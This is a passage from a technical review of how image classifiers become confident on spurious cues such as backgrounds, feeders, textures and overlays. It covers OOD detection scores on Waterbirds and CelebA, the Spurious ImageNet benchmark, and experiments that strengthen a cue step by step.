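Other scores use the network's internal features instead of its logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. The Gram score compares the correlations between features with those in the training pictures. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score reduced the false-positive rate for unrelated pictures from 47.5% with softmax to 0.8%, but it reduced the rate for empty scenes only to 69.4%.

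Later studies disagree about which score is better. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) repeated the tests with match rates of about 90% on Waterbirds and 80% on CelebA. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) used ResNet-50 and a 90% match rate on Waterbirds. Its CelebA networks classified blond hair instead of grey. The table lists false-positive rates for cue-only pictures.

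| Study and dataset | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, Waterbirds | 74.7% | 74.2% | 69.4% | 58.3% |
| Regmi, Waterbirds | 60.4% | 59.2% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| Zohrabi and colleagues, Waterbirds | 87.9% | 89.2% | 49.2% | – |
| Ming and colleagues, CelebA | 83.7% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| Regmi, CelebA | 56.0% | 55.2% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| Zohrabi and colleagues, CelebA | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.0% | – |

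The Mahalanobis score did better than softmax on Waterbirds in two studies and much worse in the third. The softmax rate varied more between studies than the match rate alone could plausibly explain, so details of training must matter a great deal. Still, more than half of the cue-only pictures passed the softmax threshold in every study.

Zohrabi and colleagues also scored pictures by their distance from the nearest training pictures. On Waterbirds, only 4.8% of the empty scenes passed, so the network's features contained information about the bird's absence that the softmax probability didn't reflect. On CelebA, 94.4% of the bald men passed even with this score.

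Their explanation is that softmax only compares the classes with each other, so a picture that resembles neither landbirds nor waterbirds can still get high confidence. They tested this by calculating distances to typical examples of each class and using them either directly or after softmax. Softmax made detection much worse on the two-class datasets, but less so on datasets with 24 or 100 classes.

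Training can lower a classifier's scores for empty scenes. Regmi changed the pixels that most affected the right class's logit until the training pictures no longer showed a recognisable object, then trained the network to give every class equal probability on these pictures. With a modified softmax score, 11.4% of the empty Waterbirds scenes passed, while accuracy on birds was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% under ordinary training. For CelebA, Regmi altered the pictures with random noise, and 42.6% of the images of bald men still passed.

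### Why the confidence has no upper limit

Ming and colleagues prove that a cue-only picture can reach any confidence below 100%. Their model has two classes, with normally distributed features for the object and the cue, and a linear classifier that uses both. Suppose a picture contains no object evidence in favour of either class. If $s$ is the amount of the cue, $\beta$ is a positive number that reflects how informative the cue was in training, and $\eta$ is the share of training pictures in the first class, then the log-odds of that class are

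$$2\beta s + \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

When the classes are equally common and $\beta = 1$, a cue of 1.5 gives a confidence of 95.3%, and a cue of 3 gives 99.8%. Because $s$ has no upper limit, the confidence can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

The proof also covers classifiers trained to use only features that stay informative across several environments, such as collections of photographs from different places. If the training environments don't outnumber the cue features, and the average cue in each environment isn't a combination of the averages in the others, some combination of cue features is equally informative in every training environment. The classifier can then use that combination even though it has nothing to do with the object.

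The theorem proves that a classifier can be very confident on some cue-only images, but not that such images are common. A typical lake image contains a typical amount of the cue, so the classifier's confidence would be moderate unless the cue was very reliable. The theorem also assumes that the classifier is linear in the cue, whereas a real network's response might level off. If the cue was uninformative in training, $\beta$ is zero and the formula gives only the class frequencies, so the theorem can't explain why 60% of the empty scenes passed at a match rate of 50%.

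### Splitting a logit into components

A high probability for an object that isn't in the image is more striking from a classifier with 1,000 classes than from one with only two, because the larger classifier has many other classes available. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for cues that make networks predict a class even when its object is absent.

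They started from the products of features and weights that add up to a class's logit. Let $\psi(x)$ be the list of these products for picture $x$, and $\bar\psi$ its average over the class's training pictures. Principal component analysis finds directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the products vary most within the class, for example because some pictures contain a feeder and others don't. The contribution of direction $v_l$ to the logit is

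$$\alpha_l(x) = \left(\sum_j v_{lj}\right)\left(v_l \cdot (\psi(x) - \bar\psi)\right)$$

These contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the logit. Suppose the constant for "hummingbird" is 6, and a photograph of a feeder gets +5 from the feeder component and −4 from all the others combined. The logit is 7, and would be 2 without the feeder component.

The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. With such a network, changing a plain grey picture to increase one component tends to produce something people can recognise, while with an ordinary network it would produce noise. For each class, they made these pictures for the 128 most variable components and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class.

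One of the researchers then looked at each generated picture, the five training photographs with the largest contribution from the component, and heat maps of the image areas responsible. A component counted as spurious if the pictures consistently showed something other than the class's object and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas away from it. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

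### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

One of these components responded to red hummingbird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. In the training set, feeders appear only with hummingbirds, so they are a very reliable cue when present.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. The robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled the selected examples "hummingbird". The same four networks labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Two of the feeder photographs showed bees, which the networks could have labelled correctly because "bee" is an ImageNet class, but they still labelled both photographs "hummingbird".

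*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) gives more examples. Each picture clearly shows an object from one ImageNet class, but an additional object that belongs to no ImageNet class leads the network to choose a class that isn't in the picture. The effect was also strong in large transformers such as ViT-L/16.

Two classes can also share a cue. Jets of water appear in pictures of fountains and, more often, in pictures of fireboats, and the networks labelled many fountains "fireboat". Ordinary test accuracy would reflect this mistake, but not the mistake of labelling an empty feeder "hummingbird", because the test set has no class for empty feeders.

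### The Spurious ImageNet test

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, all showing the class's cue without its object. They ranked photographs from a collection of nine million by the strength of the spurious component. They then kept those that two people agreed were free of the object and that at least two of four networks had assigned to the class. This selection makes the dataset useful for comparing networks, but the error rate on it would greatly exaggerate how often a network wrongly assigns such photographs to the class.

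They measured how well the classifier's probability for a class separates ordinary test pictures of that class from its cue-only photographs. The score for "hummingbird" is the chance that a random hummingbird test picture gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random cue-only photograph for that class. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The table gives the average over the 100 classes.

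| Network | Additional training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Average separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | None | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

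Training on more data helped more than changing the type of network. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it penalizes a network for confusing them with flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Fine-tuning the networks on the usual 1,000 classes removed some of this benefit. For example, the score of BEiTv2-L, a large transformer, fell from 0.951 to 0.921.

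The score can be high even when the network's confidence on the cue-only photographs is high. If every photograph of a hummingbird got a confidence of 0.99 and every photograph of an empty feeder got 0.95, the score would be a perfect 1. The ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the cue-only photographs, which showed handwriting. For "puck", it scored 0.69 and gave that label to all 75 cue-only photographs. The puck in an ice hockey picture is often too small to see, so the network seems to have learned to recognise the players and the rink instead.

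In 2025, Zohrabi and colleagues used the same photographs to test detection scores for a ResNet-50. With softmax, 74.1% of the cue-only photographs passed a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures. With the Mahalanobis score, 90.5% passed, although that score had done better than softmax on their version of Waterbirds.

### Probabilities for thirty unselected photographs

In a smaller test, Neuhaus and colleagues avoided the selection problem by collecting ten photographs each of feeders, canalside buildings and US flags without using any network to choose them. They ran the robust ResNet-50 on these pictures before and after setting every positive contribution from the class's spurious components to zero, and reported the probabilities themselves.

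| Class and cue | Labelled as the class | Average probability of the class | Labelled as the class, cue removed | Average probability, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, feeder | 6 of 10 | 0.57 | 3 of 10 | 0.13 |
| Gondola, buildings | 8 of 10 | 0.61 | 4 of 10 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole, US flag | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 0.05 |

The averages include photographs that the network labelled as something else, in which the class in question can't have had a probability above 0.5. The network's average confidence when it labelled a photograph "hummingbird" must therefore have been at least 0.62. The minimum is 0.64 for "gondola" and 0.79 for "flagpole".

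This is direct evidence that a cue can produce substantial softmax confidence in an absent object. The drop after removing the components also shows that most of that confidence came from them, and removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.6 points. But the researchers chose cues they already knew to be strong, and tested only the network with the lowest separation score in their comparison. Transferring the correction to an ordinary ResNet-50 raised its separation score on Spurious ImageNet only from 0.851 to 0.860, perhaps partly because the researchers had to approximate components found in the robust network.

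## Making the cue stronger step by step

A swap compares only two versions of a picture, as when Sahoo and colleagues moved a bird from land to water. Testing many strengths of a cue gives a curve, which can show differences between classifiers that a single swap would miss. One classifier may lose a little confidence in "landbird" with every extra strip of water, while another stays at 95% until a certain amount of water reverses its answer, yet both could give the same result when the background is swapped from forest to lake.

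Psychologists have long used experiments that vary a stimulus in small steps. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes some in which people classified sounds spaced evenly between "ba" and "da", or faces that changed gradually from Kennedy's to Clinton's.

### The curve that addition predicts

Suppose a woodpecker adds 2 to the log-odds of "landbird" and each strip of water adds 1 to the log-odds of "waterbird". The bird stays the same as the water increases:

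| Strips of water | Log-odds of "waterbird" | Probability of "waterbird" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 98% |

If every strip of water adds the same evidence, the log-odds form a straight line and the probability forms an S-shaped curve. Confidence falls to 50% where the evidence from the bird and the water balances, then rises again. If the classifier used only the water, its confidence would start at 50% and only rise.

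A sudden jump in probability doesn't rule out that the cues' effects add. If the bird contributed 20 to the log-odds and each strip contributed 10 in the opposite direction, the probability of "waterbird" would go from 0.005% with one strip to 99.995% with three. The log-odds would still form a straight line, so an experimenter needs them to tell a steep trade-off from a real switch. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) fits a line, a step and an S-shaped curve to the use of a colour cue over the course of learning, then compares the fits. The same comparison would work for cue intensity.

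Averaging over pictures can also hide abrupt switches. If the probability for each of ten pictures jumps at a different amount of water, the average climbs gradually, and only the curves for individual pictures would show the jumps.

### More texture in the picture

Wolff and Wolff took the conflict pictures by Geirhos and colleagues, masked the backgrounds to white, and then blended the original texture back in by degrees. As the background texture got stronger, a ResNet-50 chose the texture's class more often, and the increase was roughly linear. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 33.7% matched the texture on a white background and 78.6% on the original background. If the increase were exactly linear, the network would switch from mostly shape to mostly texture at about 36% of the background's full strength.

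They found a similar relation with the size of the object on a white background. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but quarters its textured area, so a smaller object has less texture relative to shape. The relation isn't linear over the whole range, though. Halving the width lowered the texture's share by 21.4 points, but halving it again lowered the share by only 1.4 more, compared with the drop of about 11 that a linear relation would predict.

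A single figure for texture bias is therefore one point on a curve, and the choice of test pictures determines which point. Wolff and Wolff lowered the same network's texture bias from 78.6% to 10.9% by changing only the pictures. The same change to the pictures can also have a larger effect at one point on the curve than at another. Removing pictures with incomplete shapes, such as a knife without its tip, lowered the texture's share by only 1.8 points on the original backgrounds but by 6.5 points on white. Jiang and colleagues note that a network that answers with the texture may still represent the shape in its internal features.

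The curve also differs between networks. Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background texture in six steps and tested whether a network's features for a picture were more similar to those of a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. Every network matched pictures by shape more often as the texture faded, but an ordinary ResNet-50 went from 2% shape matches to slightly over half, while the vision transformers reached 70% to 80%. A ranking of networks by texture bias could therefore depend on the background strength used. A weakness of the measure is that even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly favored shape matches, perhaps because the matching shapes overlapped pixel for pixel.

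Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on simple shapes, textures and coloured circles, then tested them on pictures whose two features came from different classes. The networks preferred features that covered more pixels, whatever their type. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. All of these experiments recorded choices, so they show that choices respond to cue intensity but not that confidence rises with it.

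### A texture that is right more often

Park and colleagues instead varied the reliability of a texture. They overlaid textures on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, with a different texture for each of the ten classes. They fitted the simple classifiers on seven fixed image representations, from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks. The table shows the average results on conflict pictures, in which the overlay belonged to the wrong class. I calculated the last column, which is the log-odds that a perfect statistician would give the texture's class against any one other class.

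| Texture matched the label in training | Correct answers | Answers that followed the texture | Ideal weight of the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 0 |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 2.2 |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | No limit |

The step from 75% to 100% accounts for 74% of the total fall in accuracy and 70% of the total rise in texture answers. It looks like a sudden switch, but the additive account predicts something similar. If the texture matches with probability $p$ and the mismatches are spread evenly over the other nine classes, its ideal weight is

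$$\ln\frac{9p}{1-p}$$

The ideal weight on the texture rises by 1.1 at each step from 10% to 75%, then without limit as the match rate $p$ approaches 100%. At 100%, the texture matches the class in every training picture, and only the penalty on large weights limits how much the classifier relies on it. The ideal weight would be 4.4 at 90% and 6.8 at 99%, so measurements at these two rates would show where the steep rise begins.

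Park and colleagues report that accuracy falls by 0.187 per unit of reliability, but that slope matches a line through only the first four rows. Between 75% and 100% reliability, accuracy falls about seven times as steeply.

The steep rise in texture answers doesn't always come at the end. In whole networks trained on these pictures, the share of texture answers rose from 6.8% to 29.0%, 55.8%, 74.7% and 100%, with most of the increase before the 75% step. These networks were also worse at recognising the objects. With an uninformative texture, they were right on only 30.5% of the conflict pictures, compared with 56.9% for the classifiers on fixed features. This may explain the difference, because a less reliable cue is enough to outweigh weak object evidence.

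The benefit of an unreliable texture disappeared quickly when the researchers further trained the networks that had learned with a 10% match rate, using pictures in which the texture was a strong clue. Texture answers rose from 6.8% to 82.7% after one pass through those pictures and reached 100% after 48 passes. Degrading the training pictures didn't stop the classifiers on fixed features from relying on texture either. When the pictures were degraded but the texture always matched, 77.3% of the classifiers' answers on conflict pictures followed the texture.

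Other experiments also found that strengthening a cue increases its effect. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks misclassified ships with a small patch more often when more of the dog pictures in training carried the same patch. Hermann and colleagues compared networks with an ideal statistical classifier on Waterbirds, where the bird was an almost perfectly reliable cue. As the background became more reliable, the gap in accuracy between matching and conflicting pictures grew much more for the networks than for the ideal classifier. The networks gave the background more weight than its reliability justified, so the ideal weights in the table are only a guide to what a real network learns.

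### A stronger overlay also hides the object

The next table shows Park and colleagues' full results for fixed features at four overlay strengths. Each cell gives the share of answers on conflict pictures that were correct, then the share that matched the texture.

| Overlay strength | Texture matched 10% | Texture matched 75% | Texture matched 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4% / 3.3% | 62.1% / 18.9% | 28.2% / 60.3% |
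| 0.25 | 62.2% / 4.3% | 51.7% / 24.9% | 15.8% / 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% / 4.9% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 11.4% / 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% / 5.6% | 38.3% / 34.3% | 7.8% / 90.3% |

In the 10% column, accuracy falls by 18.4 points but texture answers rise by only 2.3, and even that rise probably has little to do with the texture's class. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, one ninth of them would match the texture by chance, making up 3.3% of all answers at the weakest overlay and 5.3% at the strongest. The researchers found almost exactly these percentages. The overlay seems to have hurt these classifiers by hiding the object rather than by adding evidence for another class.

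In the other two columns, the texture accounts for far more than a ninth of the errors. At a 75% match rate, its share is 50% with the weakest overlay and 56% with the strongest. At a 100% match rate, the shares are 84% and 98%. The curves also flatten as the overlay gets stronger. At a 100% match rate, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.25 adds 18 points to the texture's share, but raising it from 0.35 to 0.50 adds only 5, partly because the share is already close to 100%.

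These curves don't show the effect of intensity alone, because the researchers seem to have retrained the classifiers at each strength. A stronger overlay was then easier to learn from in training as well as more visible in the test images. To isolate intensity, they would have to train a classifier once and change only the test images, as Wolff and Wolff did.

### More cue-following answers without more confidence

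Confidence can rise or fall as more answers follow a cue. Suppose we show a classifier many pictures of landbirds and gradually add water to the backgrounds. Some birds are clearer than others, and their evidence for "landbird" is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in log-odds. At each step, the water provides the same amount of evidence for "waterbird" in every picture, and the classifier subtracts this from the evidence for "landbird".

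| Evidence from water | Answers that follow the water | Average confidence of those answers | Average confidence of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 74% |
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 83% |

The share of answers that follow the water rises linearly, as in Wolff and Wolff's experiment. Confidence in those answers also rises, but average confidence across all answers falls and then recovers.

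A second classifier could choose whichever cue is stronger but always report 90% confidence. It would give the same answer as the first classifier to every picture, so its share of water answers would also rise from 0% to 100%. A study that recorded only the chosen class couldn't distinguish the two.

Park and colleagues' main results are of this kind. Confidence enters these results only through the calibration error in their composite score, which their CIFAR-10 tables leave out. For the handwritten digits, the same calculation as before shows that average confidence is at most 80% at a match rate of 10%, 79% at 25%, 78% at 50% and 76% at 75%.

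Over those four, the share of texture answers rose from 5.1% to 31.3%, while the upper limit on average confidence fell slightly. The average itself could have risen or fallen within that limit. The figures guarantee a high average only at a match rate of 100%. The false-positive rates for empty scenes at three match rates had a similar problem, since they could stay flat while confidence rose.

### Curves of the probability itself

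Few experiments plot a classifier's probability against the strength of a cue that conflicts with the object. Penzel and Denzler (2025) come closest in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They trained three networks to tell cats from dogs: one on animals of all colours, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. They then instructed an image editor to turn a light dog's fur black, and raised the strength of the instruction in 91 small steps.

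As the fur got darker, the softmax probability of "cat" crossed 50% for both networks with biased training. The network trained on dark cats changed its answer from "dog" to "cat", and the other changed from "cat" to "dog" somewhat more abruptly. The unbiased network always answered "dog", although its probability of "cat" also rose. Darkening the background instead of the fur changed the probabilities much less.

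Penzel and Denzler conclude that both biased networks ignored the animal in this picture and used the fur colour. They can't have done this for every picture, because on test sets with the opposite pairing of colour and animal they were still right 46% and 48% of the time. A network that used only colour would have been wrong almost every time.

They also calculated the average size of the change in probability per step, which was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. This measure counts rises and falls alike, so it can't replace the curve, and the similar averages don't necessarily mean that the networks are almost equally sensitive to fur colour. The unbiased network's probability must have gone both up and down, because a curve that only rises and never reaches 50% can average at most 0.0055 over 91 steps.

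When the test was repeated on ten cats and ten dogs, the biased networks changed their predictions at different edit strengths for different pictures, so the average curve was smoother than many of the individual ones. Part of the variation came from the editor, which began darkening some animals at lower strengths than others. The horizontal axis measures how strongly the editor followed the instruction, not how dark the fur was, so the shape of the curve isn't a direct test of addition.

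In some collections of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles. In a second experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained networks on data in which half the moles had such patches. They then gradually blended patches into ten pictures of melanoma that the networks had classified correctly, using five patches for each. On average, a ResNet-18 changed its answer from melanoma to harmless as the patches became stronger. Its probability changed by 0.0053 per step, compared with 0.0006 for a network trained without patches. Both networks were tested with the same patches covering the same skin, so hiding part of the picture can't explain most of the difference.

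This experiment provides the best evidence that a stronger cue can gradually move a classifier's probability from the right class to the wrong one while the object stays the same. But it covers only ten lesions, and the published curve averages over pictures, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities for each picture changed gradually or abruptly.

The response can also change during training, so a curve from a finished network describes only one moment in its training. Penzel and Denzler turned the hair on a young face grey after each pass through the training data and measured the effect on an age classifier. For one type of network, the effect rose and fell sharply between passes, although the network classified the unedited face correctly every time.

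### Blended pictures and noise

Blending two photographs also gives a curve, but one object fades as the other appears. Near the middle, a classifier with many classes can choose a third one. *Extracurricular Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an equal blend of a sandbar and a volcano was classified as a "yurt". A classifier with 1,000 classes may therefore give an unrelated answer when object and cue are balanced, instead of assigning each a 50% probability.

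The shape of the curve also depends on training. Networks trained on blended pictures, with labels blended in the same proportions, change more evenly from one class to the other, according to *mixup* (2017), which introduced the method. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) proposes plotting logits against the blending weight on real data to test how linear the change is.

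Some studies vary the object instead of a conflicting cue. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) measured the softmax probability of the right class as less and less of a picture remained visible. It also recorded the largest drop between neighbouring patch sizes. This drop occurred at different sizes for different pictures, so an average curve would again look smoother than the curves for individual pictures. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the log-odds of models' answers as the difference in contrast between two noise patches, or in size between two circles, increased, but these pictures contained no conflict between cues.

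Confidence can rise even without a meaningful cue. *On Mixup Training* (2019) added more and more random noise to photographs, moving them further from the training data. An ordinary VGG-16 lost confidence at first and then quickly regained it. This pattern resembles the additive curve for a strengthening cue, although the noise wasn't evidence for any particular class. An experimenter who strengthens an overlay should therefore also test an equally strong overlay that never accompanied any class in training.
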